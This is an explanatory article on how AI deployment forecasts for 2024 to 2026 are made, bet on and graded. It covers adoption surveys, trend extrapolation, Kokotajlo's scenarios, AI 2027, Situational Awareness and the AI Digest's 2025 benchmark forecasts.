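# Forecasting visible AI deployments for 2024 to 2026, and testing the forecasts with public bets

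## Checkable forecasts of AI deployment and the reasons for betting on them

A forecast of AI deployment is a prediction of which AI products, services or uses will exist by a certain date. Deployment means that customers, firms or the public use a system, so laboratory results and staged demonstrations do not count. Company heads, investors, researchers and bloggers constantly make such forecasts, but most are too vague to check. A smaller group writes forecasts precise enough for a stranger to mark right or wrong, and some of these forecasters bet money on them.

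### From a vague claim to a forecast

The claim that AI agents will transform work soon has no deadline. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task in several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a year in his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, where he wrote that in 2025 we "may see" the first agents "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". That is more precise than "soon", but it doesn't specify how many agents, in which companies, or how large a change in output would count as material, and "may see" is compatible with any outcome.

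At the end of 2025, observers disagreed about whether AI agents had arrived as predicted. Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, said they had not, and described OpenAI's own agent spending fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. Palazzolo and Muppidi, in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*, called Altman overly optimistic. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had predicted in January that agents would not happen, and in his review of the year, *2025*, he judged himself half right. He found that no all-purpose assistant had appeared, but that agents that do useful work over several steps had, above all for coding and search. Newport and Willison describe much the same world, with good coding agents and no digital office worker, but they differ over what "agent" was supposed to mean.

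A checkable forecast needs an event, a date, a source of evidence and a probability. Suppose someone had written this at the end of 2025: "McKinsey's next yearly survey on AI, published by 31 December 2026, will report that at least 35% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion are scaling AI agents. Probability: 60%." The 2025 figure was 27%. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reported 40%, so this invented forecast would have come true. A forecast of any rise among smaller organisations would have failed, because their share stayed at 22%. A forecast that more respondents would credit AI with some effect on operating earnings would also have failed, because that share was 37%, about the same as the year before. A prediction that AI will "transform work" could refer to any of these measures, so a forecaster has to choose one before the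 results are published.

A forecast needs to specify its data source as carefully as the event it predicts, because estimates of the share of firms using AI vary widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share between 17% and 20% for American businesses from December 2025 to May 2026, while *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put it at 69%, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, the share is 18% when all firms count equally and 32% when they are weighted by number of employees. Among individuals, about 41% report using generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

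A source can also change while a forecast is running. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services"; it then began asking about use in any business function. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18%. Anyone who had bet in 2024 that the official rate would pass 15% by the end of 2025 could have won just because the question changed. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found that the wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the questionnaire began referring to "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order.

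### Capability, benchmark, deployment and effect

Forecasts about AI fall into four groups by subject, and people often switch between them without noticing. Of the four published examples below, two come from *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, in which Ren and Khoja (2025) replace the phrase "AI is going to change everything", which they consider not very useful, with a long list of dated probabilities. The third comes from American businesses' answers to Census Bureau questions about their plans. The fourth is the median answer of 421 people to a survey run by the AI Digest, a forecasting project, and analysed by the research group Epoch AI.

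| Subject | Question | Published forecast | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can an AI system do when someone tries to make it do so? | By March 2027, agents succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more: 90% | Ren and Khoja |
| Benchmark | How does it score on a fixed set of test problems? | By August 2026, a score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems: 85% | Ren and Khoja |
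| Deployment | Who uses it? | Between 20% and 23% of US businesses will use AI within six months (asked December 2025 to May 2026) | Firms surveyed by the U.S. Census Bureau |
| Effect | What changes as a result? | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together reach $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025 | Respondents analysed by Epoch AI |

Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which for a fast-growing company is much more than it earned over the year.

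With coding agents, the capability, the high benchmark score, wide deployment and the effects on customers arrived at different times. Willison traces the pattern to OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which gave ChatGPT a rough form of the capability in early 2023 by letting it write and run programs. The high benchmark score came in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model raised the best result on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. Wide deployment came in 2025. Anthropic released its agent Claude Code that February, and by its account the product reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in November. The effects on customers appear in the 2026 figures, but they are uneven. Nearly a third of the respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues said that their organisations had decided against buying some piece of software because they could build it with coding agents. Yet 95.7% of American firms told the Census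 Bureau, in a survey that ended in February 2026, that AI had not changed their headcount over the previous six months. A forecast that "AI will be writing software by 2024" is therefore right, early or wrong depending on which of the four its author meant.

People who forecast one of these measures well can miss badly on another. The AI Digest's respondents came very close on some benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. They underestimated revenue by almost a factor of two, as the three companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling an up-to-date figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers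 or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Firms also have a mixed record of forecasting their own behavior. Managers seem to predict fairly well whether they will adopt AI, but much less well what will follow. At the start of 2025, about 9% of American businesses planned to be using AI within six months, and the actual rate matched that by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). The later forecast in the table also held up. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultant Kent Applied, puts the rate at 24.6% for late September and early October 2026. But in McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the next year, and only about half that share reported a reduction a year later.

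### Probabilities, calibration and odds

When a forecast includes a probability, readers know how surprised to be by the outcome. Without one, forecasters who wrote "will" and "may" can both claim credit if the event happens, and the one who wrote "may" can deny having been wrong if it doesn't. A single outcome is a weak test of a single probability, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But a set of forecasts can be tested for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the things they call 80% likely happen.

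Ren and Khoja put 85% on each of six predictions that fall due between 2026 and 2030, so if they are well calibrated, about five of the six should come true. Six is a small sample, and the outcomes may not be independent, because one burst of general progress could settle several of them together. The predictions include legal briefs without invented cases, a number theory paper of the highest quality and nearly all computer-aided design work. Someone who always quotes the long-run average can also be well calibrated without telling anyone anything new, so forecasters use additional measures such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome.

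The odds a person accepts on a bet imply a probability. Someone willing to risk $3 to win $1 is acting as though the chance of winning were at least 75%, the break-even probability for those stakes. In 2012, the statistician Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election, while the television host Joe Scarborough insisted that the race was even. Silver offered Scarborough a $1,000 bet, later raised to $2,000, with the money going to the Red Cross, as The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet on the election?* recounts. At equal stakes of $1,000, someone who put Obama's chance at 73.6% would expect to gain $472 on average by betting on him, and someone who put it at 50% would expect to break even. The offer was consistent with Silver's forecast, but it showed only that he thought Obama more likely than not to win. To express 73.6% as a bet, Silver would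 have had to put up about $2.79 for each dollar from Scarborough.

### Where such forecasts appear

Checkable forecasts about AI reach the public in four main forms.

- In a bet between named people, two sides agree on terms and stakes, as Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu did in 2022 with critics who expected much faster progress than they did.
- In a prediction market, many people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a running estimate of its probability.
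- In a survey or tournament, organisers put the same questions to everyone and compare the answers with the outcomes.
- In a self-graded scorecard, one person publishes predictions and later marks them, as Willison did with the one about agents.

Only the first two need money. A scorecard does not need an opponent either, so it is the easiest to start but also the easiest to grade generously.

### The case for betting

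Tabarrok's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012) makes the standard argument that a bet costs a bluffer more than an honest forecaster, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. Tabarrok was defending Silver against the New York Times, which then published Silver's forecasts and had objected that a wager gives a forecaster an interest in the result. He replied that a forecaster who means the stated odds should accept either side of a modest bet, and could let a coin flip decide which. The same test applies to AI, where many of the most vocal forecasters work for AI companies or invest in them. A chief executive who predicts a year of agents may win customers and loses little if the prediction fails. Being asked to take either side of a bet at stated odds would make that executive think about what the odds should be.

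Some of the benefit of betting comes from agreeing on the terms. Two people who disagree about whether AI will "transform work" must settle on an event, a date and a source before they can bet, and in doing so they may discover that they expect the same things.

Bryan Caplan, an economist who bets often, concedes in Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows* that one bet is weak evidence, because the loser may simply have offered foolish odds. He relies instead on his whole record, which was 14 wins out of 14 when he wrote. The chance of winning all 14 would be 1 in 16,384 if each bet were a coin toss, but these bets were not. A record means little without the odds, because a person who accepts only lopsided bets will win most of them.

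The main reason to make checkable near-term forecasts about AI is that claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, often concern the 2030s or later, and nobody can wait that long to find out whom to believe. People who expect AGI soon usually have expectations for next year too, and those can be checked sooner. Ren and Khoja's list, for example, runs from a test score due in August 2026, to AI systems that can do a remote employee's job by the end of 2027 (65%), to a doubling of world output within four years by 2040 (75%). Results on the early items give some evidence about whom to believe on the later ones, though perhaps not much. When Epoch AI split the AI Digest's respondents into those who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 and those who expected it later, the two groups had forecast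 2025 about equally well.

### Doubts about betting

Most bets between individuals are small. A thousand dollars will not make a well-paid researcher careful, and may be a small price for the attention a bet attracts. Larger stakes make bluffing more expensive, but they also make hedging worthwhile. The economist Noah Smith raised this problem in an essay quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, noting that a bet may be insurance. A programmer who fears losing work to AI could sensibly bet on rapid progress while thinking it unlikely, because the winnings would arrive when the salary stopped.

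Another objection is that people bet on what they can settle, which may be only a proxy for what they disagree about. This is the most damaging objection to bets on AI because well-written terms do not remove it. For example, a clear bet on the share of large firms scaling agents would not settle a disagreement about profits.

The remaining doubts concern manners and motives. Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-author, suspected that enthusiasts for betting mainly enjoy seeing others get their comeuppance. Caplan, at the economics site Econlib (2013), denied it and pointed to his personal oath never to shame a losing opponent, who he said has "far more honor" than people who only talk. Cowen also feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan answered, again at Econlib, that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down under criticism. That answer works better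 for a blunt public prediction than for a tentative one, which the forecaster may never have meant to defend at any odds. Another contributor to Econlib compares the pressure to bet to boys daring a friend to pull a girl's ponytail and calling him afraid when he declines, although he may only be polite. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of what someone believes, and an accepted bet with published terms is better evidence, whatever the bettors' motives.

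### Why 2024 to 2026

Many earlier forecasts came due between 2024 and 2026. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded it every year since. Daniel Kokotajlo, later an OpenAI researcher, wrote a year-by-year scenario in 2021 that ran to 2026. Forecasters who wanted an answer within a few years, but with enough time for things to change, repeatedly chose dates in the middle of the decade. Altman's claim about 2025 and the AI Digest's survey for the end of that year came later.

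OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In September 2023 the Census Bureau began asking American businesses every two weeks whether they used AI, and 3.7% said that month that they did. The survey gave forecasters of AI's spread through American firms a fortnightly series to check their predictions against, which they had lacked in 2018. By 2024 they also had a year of readings to extrapolate from.

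## How trends and scenarios are turned into dated predictions

Forecasters make dated predictions mainly by extending a trend or writing a scenario. Extending a trend means projecting a measured quantity forward at an assumed growth rate. A scenario writer starts from the present, works out what is most likely to happen over the next year, and uses the result as the starting point for the year after.

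### Extending a trend

An extrapolation needs a series of measurements, a growth rate and a date. For example, the Census Bureau's survey showed 3.7% of American businesses using AI in September 2023 and about 9% at the end of June 2025, a rise of 5.3 percentage points in 21 months, or about a quarter of a point a month. A forecaster who continued that straight line to November 2025 would have predicted 10.3%. One who assumed steady percentage growth, at about 4.3% a month, would have predicted 11.1%. The survey showed about 10%, close to both forecasts. For October 2026, the same two methods give 13% and 18%. The survey showed 24.6% then, but the Bureau had broadened its question in the meantime, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the earlier figures.

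Forecasters can also start from a milestone and estimate its date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate when AI will reach the level of an "Automated Coder", meaning that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. All three work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded. They extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they expect uplift minus 1 to grow steadily.

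Kokotajlo's middle guesses are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (2^4.25 ≈ 19), or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this predicts an Automated Coder in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time, using other values that the update mentions.

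| Input changed | Months to wait | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4, from an April 2026 survey of the same staff | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |
| Required uplift of 32, from the group's fuller model | 25 | September 2028 |

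The least certain input is the present level of uplift, although it should be easy to estimate, and it alone can move the date by two and a half years. The group gets similar dates by extrapolating revenue or the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and this agreement gives Kokotajlo some confidence. But those extrapolations also involve judgement. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group assumed five- to sevenfold growth because it expected a slowdown. The group also concedes that its members may have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

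### Writing a scenario year by year

An extrapolation gives one number but doesn't show what people will do with the technology. Kokotajlo (2021) tried to predict that too in *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He posted the result on 6 August 2021, nearly sixteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He still used trends in places. For the falling cost of training a large model, he mostly adopted a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and sped it up.

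A story with this much detail is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contains twenty independent claims and each is 90% likely, the chance that all twenty hold is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and on average two will fail. If each is 80% likely, the chance that all hold is about 1%. Real claims are not fully independent, which improves the odds somewhat. Building each year on the last doesn't remove the problem. If each of five years has a 70% chance of following the story, given that the earlier years did, the whole story has about a 17% chance of coming true.

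Kokotajlo wrote that he expected the world to diverge quickly from his scenario. He challenged anyone who later criticized him for this to produce an equally detailed and more accurate scenario that they had written in 2021. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that scenarios complement forecasts of single events. Spelling out each step can reveal a gap in a future that seemed plausible, or show that an outlandish one consists of reasonable steps. It also helps people who argue in abstract terms, such as "fast" and "slow" progress, find out whether they disagree.

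He adds that writing a scenario can raise questions nobody had asked. Once his story included chatbots with huge numbers of users, he had to consider what a chatbot would say when asked about its feelings, and how companies would train it to answer.

### The 2021 scenario

In *What 2026 looks like*, the chatbots of 2022 are fun to talk to but erratic, and intellectuals consider them shallow. Excitement becomes "insane" in 2023. Most of the new apps don't work yet, but revenue repays the cost of training within about a year. The excitement fades in 2024 when inflated hopes aren't met. By 2026, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, mostly for practical help, and many treat the chatbots as friends.

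Kokotajlo expected developers to combine many calls to a model into what he called "bureaucracies". One part might interpret a request to buy a USB stick while another compares prices and places the order. Developers now call much the same thing a scaffold, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In the story, bureaucracies are barely useful in 2022. By 2025 companies care less about making models bigger than about running them for longer before they answer, and in 2026 "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned". The technology for those assistants comes from a system that learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, at the level of human experts.

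The story's political forecasts are darker. By 2024 the United States and China are fighting over computer chips with export controls and tariffs, while new factories ease a worldwide chip shortage. The shortage returns in 2026. Governments, parties and technology companies use language models to shift opinion. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories (Western left, Western right, Chinese and Russian), each with its own censorship and propaganda. Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election, a detail mentioned in passing.

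In February 2025, an outside reader extracted 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 from the text and graded them in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Claims | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| Sum | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The bottom row of the table is the sum of the yearly rows. The published totals were 19, 8 and 6, which add up to only 33. By either set of totals, more than half the claims were right. Accuracy fell for later years, as expected when a forecast builds each year on the one before.

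The marks are rough. The reader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search. One of the 2022 claims, "the hype is building", would have been hard to mark wrong. The reader counted the prediction that excitement would fade in 2024 among the worst misses, but someone replied that it had been completely right. The reader also listed the claim that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive hits. Collier counts it as a miss because some companies did train one, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

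In the same interview, Kokotajlo said he had also "basically missed" on propaganda, which had spread less than he feared, although he thinks the true effect is hard to measure. One of his explanations is that technology companies seemed to be using moderation to steer public debate in 2021, and he assumed the trend would continue with better tools. Instead, the practice became unfashionable and some of the companies changed political sides. He also accepted that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. Most of the new plants ran late, and the chip shortage grew worse.

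But he underestimated chatbot usage. He had predicted hundreds of millions of regular users for 2026, and he put the actual number in the billions.

He predicted roughly when agents would arrive but was wrong about how they would be developed. As he expected, companies combined language models with the trial-and-error training that had produced game-playing programs, but they trained on mathematics, coding and web research rather than games. A system named Cicero reached the Diplomacy milestone in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, and assistants were not developed from it. He had also imagined assistants that play video games with their users. He said he should have done some rough calculations first, because processing live video is very expensive and the feature would earn little. His forecast would have scored better if it had named only the product and the year and left out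 his explanation.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027*, which contains many numerical predictions, in April 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each number, the group estimated the pace of events relative to the scenario, where 1 means events kept to its schedule and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

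| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Pace of 1 | 1.04 or 0.66 |

The last row has two results because the graph that the group published in 2025 contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, and at 1.04 times the pace on a curve corrected to match the underlying model. The corrected curve is more useful for estimating when advanced AI will arrive, but the published graph is a fairer test of the forecast because it was the only version readers had, and an opponent in a bet would have insisted on using it.

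The group concluded that overall progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, so the group averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the fifteen predictions directly gives higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The score for research speed is especially hard to interpret. After the scenario appeared, a trial by the evaluation group METR found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start, which left their estimate for late 2025 at about the level they had originally given for early 2025. The AI Futures Project (2026) suggests that this "arguably" makes the score too harsh. AI's contribution to research speed did grow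 over the year, but from a lower base than the scenario assumed.

The scenario also predicted that by mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as "personal assistants" that could order a burrito through the delivery service DoorDash or add up the month's expenses in a budget spreadsheet, and that these agents would struggle to gain wide use. The group says this "seems correct". As evidence it cites ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and it adds without figures that few people used such agents. This judgment is reasonable, and it fits Newport's account of the same product struggling with a drop-down menu. But booking a trip is not one of the tasks the scenario named, and the scenario set no threshold for wide use, so someone who had bet against the prediction could have disputed the result on both points.

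The forecasts about specialised coding agents have firmer support. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million in annualised revenue by September 2025. In the scenario, such agents take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams, but the group did not find especially heavy use of this kind. It also found that the leading American company was up to two months ahead of its American rivals, rather than the three to nine months it had written in the scenario.

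In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. The two gradings are not strictly comparable, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow. It judged the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", to be very close to events. It marked the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", as a miss because it saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and prioritized computing power. It also did not think the leading American companies had reached the level of security described in the scenario. By late November the group had not published another grading.

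One prediction in the August update shows how much discretion a grader has. In the scenario, Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. The measured gap is seven months in the update on the group's own site and four months in the forum copy, but both versions rate the prediction "basically right".

The largest error in August concerned how prominent AI would be in the public mind. AI seemed much more prominent to the group's members than it had a year earlier, so they wondered whether they had picked a poor survey question. A commenter on the forum replied that forecasters mostly hear from people who already care about AI, and that the survey deserved more trust than their impressions. One forecaster accepted the general point but suggested that the measure should perhaps not count at all towards the pace of AI, because capabilities do not depend on public awareness.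 That is a sound reason to leave it out of an estimate of AI timelines, but not out of the forecasters' record.

The group uses these gradings to revise its dates, assuming that events will continue to arrive at the measured fraction of the scenario's pace. An event that the story places 20 months after publication would take about 31 months at 65% of the pace, or 27 months at 75%. By this method, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the Automated Coder in 2028, and the August update put it in mid-2027 if the pace is 75% and early 2028 if it is 60%. The result depends on every choice made in the grading. The forecasters give it limited weight, and their views have moved both later and earlier. FutureSearch (2026), whose staff took part in the original timelines work, reports that the scenario's authors moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved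 back in early 2026.

### Situational Awareness after two years

*Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), relies more heavily on trends. Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Computing power for training grows by half an order of magnitude a year, about 3.2 times, and better algorithms contribute as much again, so together they multiply "effective compute" by ten each year. He then adds the gains from turning chatbots into agents. He compares GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and those of GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student's. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, which would make AGI by then "strikingly plausible".

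Forecasters can extrapolate the growth of computing power from measurements, but they have to judge how much ability each tenfold increase adds. The AI Futures Project says that most of its uncertainty about timelines comes from this judgement.

Three reviews of Aschenbrenner's essay appeared around its second anniversary. Jamie Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do*, called revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had forecast $100 billion in annualised revenue by mid-2026, and the most generous figure Harris could find was $60 billion. But Harris was writing in March, about three months before the forecast was due. In June, Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, marked three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction marked wrong was that freely downloadable models would fade while American companies kept a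 lasting lead through secret methods. Edison put the best downloadable models three to six months behind.

Edison notes that Aschenbrenner was right on a narrower reading, in which only the very best models stay proprietary. Edison chose the broader reading because the essay's case for treating model secrets as a matter of national security depends on it. Edison also published in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would change the grade. Few of the other gradings include such a rule.

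In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) separates Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology from those about politics. Aschenbrenner expected models to improve by spending far longer on a problem before answering, and within months OpenAI released o1, which does this. He also predicted that electricity supply would limit American data centres more than chip supply, and that natural gas would fill the gap. Dubach finds good support for both claims. The political predictions were less accurate. The leading AI companies did not merge into a government project, Congress did not appropriate trillions of dollars, and Washington loosened the export controls that Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten. Some of these predictions have deadlines as late as 2028, so Edison leaves the one about a government project open.

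### How far the praise holds up

The strongest praise for the 2021 scenario comes from people close to it. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that one could mistake the scenario for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Lifland, another co-author, commented on the scores in the 2025 grading, though he did not check or endorse them all. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *AI 2027*. Harris had the AI model Claude do the substantive analysis, and Edison also relied on it heavily. None of these graders was an opponent with money at stake. Still, a purely self-interested grader would not have reported a headline score of 65%, and Kokotajlo volunteers several of his misses.

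Another doubt is how much the forecasters knew that others in their field did not. Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic found the 2021 scenario about right when it appeared. Dubach similarly says that a reader of specialist newsletters and chip makers' investor presentations could have pieced together most of Aschenbrenner's infrastructure predictions. Kokotajlo answers that good predictions usually come from watching the right things before most people do and then extrapolating simply. If so, the record is stronger evidence for listening to well-informed insiders than for thinking that Kokotajlo sees further than they do. Even the insiders' ordinary view would have been valuable to an outsider in 2021. Collier says that few people were then predicting that chatbots would repay their training costs within a year or so.

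People looking back also favor the scenario that came true. Kokotajlo wrote his for a workshop where others were writing their own, and a fair test would score those scenarios too.

The gradings support the idea that the forecasts were more accurate about technology than about society. The reader who marked the 2021 scenario had that impression, Dubach reached the same conclusion about Aschenbrenner, and the errors about propaganda, China's government and public attention all fit. But some technology forecasts were wrong too. SWE-bench scores rose much more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, and the chip factory forecast also missed. On society, Kokotajlo foresaw the export controls, although they came in 2022 and he had predicted them for 2024, and he correctly expected no visible jump in economic growth by then.

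The pattern probably exists because forecasters have years of measurements for computing power and test scores, but not for the behavior of governments and parties. Revenue and user numbers fall in between, since they depend on people's choices but companies report them often enough to extrapolate. Forecasts of these numbers erred in both directions. Kokotajlo's figure for chatbot users was several times too low, and Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast looked too high in the spring of 2026, while *AI 2027* came within about 10% on OpenAI's revenue.

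## Choosing between test scores, revenue and other indicators

Anyone forecasting the spread of AI first has to decide what to measure. Most published forecasts use benchmark scores, company revenue, counts of users or rides, the risk ratings that AI companies give their own models, or opinion polls.

| Indicator | Who publishes it | How often | Who can influence it | How closely it tracks deployment |
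|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | AI companies and independent testers | With most major models | Companies can train for a test and choose which results to report; its makers can change the problems | Loosely, since a model can score well without having any customers |
| Revenue | Companies, and journalists with sources inside them | Irregularly, until a company has to file accounts | Companies, through accounting methods and the timing of announcements | Closely for paid use, but it misses free use |
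| Users or rides | Companies | Irregularly | Companies define an active user and can give the product away | Closely for reach, poorly for how much people rely on the product |
| Risk ratings | The company that built the model | With major models | The company sets the categories, runs the tests and awards the rating | Hardly at all, since they describe what a model could do without safeguards |
| Opinion polls | Polling firms | Monthly for Gallup's main question, irregularly for others | Polling firms, through their wording; other news competes for attention | Indirectly, since people can worry about products they never use |

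Revenue and user numbers can give different impressions of how widely a product is used. Hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, and most of them pay nothing, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Revenue leaves those people out, while in a user count someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as a programmer who works with an agent all day. Robotaxi rides are easier to compare with one another, but the operators choose when to announce the numbers. Official surveys such as the Census Bureau's are independent of the AI companies and measure something close to deployment, although the Bureau has interrupted its series by changing the wording.

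### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest's survey is the best evidence on how well people forecast these indicators, because it asked the same group about four of the five. Its organisers describe it in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Every question was optional, and the number of answers ranged from 317 on revenue to 380 on one benchmark.

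The organisers recruited through Twitter, their mailing list and their own networks. Several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have brought in some of their followers. Epoch AI reports that 73% of respondents claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80% of those had five years of it or less. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of respondents expected it by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly for humanity. The results therefore describe people who follow AI closely and expect it to become very capable soon. A sample of ordinary software engineers might have done quite differently.

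### Benchmark scores

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised two of the starting values sharply. The table gives the values before and after the announcement where they differ.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software written in Python | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
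| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the code that the AI starts with scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a model scores above 1 if it beats that solution.

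The median FrontierMath forecast was very close to the actual score because it combined two groups whose errors offset each other. Forecasts made before the o3 announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made afterwards were about 10 points too high. The first group's median was already out of date before 2025 began. This offsetting is an advantage of taking a median, but it doesn't mean that the typical respondent knew where the score would land.

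Several of the starting values and outcomes are also not strictly comparable:

- OpenAI measured o3's 24% on FrontierMath itself, whereas the final score comes from Epoch AI, whose own best result for o3 was 18.7%. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the solutions.
- Binksmith and colleagues refused to count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, because they understood it to be the best of five attempts.
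- They gave respondents a starting value of 35% for Cybench without knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%.
- The final RE-Bench score covers five of the seven tasks, although the question specified all seven.
- OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages.

The problem with Cybench's final score is smaller. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks and its model solved 32 of them, or 82%. If the model had failed the task that was left out, the score would have been 80%, still far above the forecast.

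Some respondents forecast scores that were too low on Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to report a high score, which would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks. They were right to consider who publishes the scores, but companies reported high ones anyway. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents guessed too high because they expected rapid gains on a score that companies work hard to improve. Epoch AI finds the shortfall slightly puzzling, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model it had tested.

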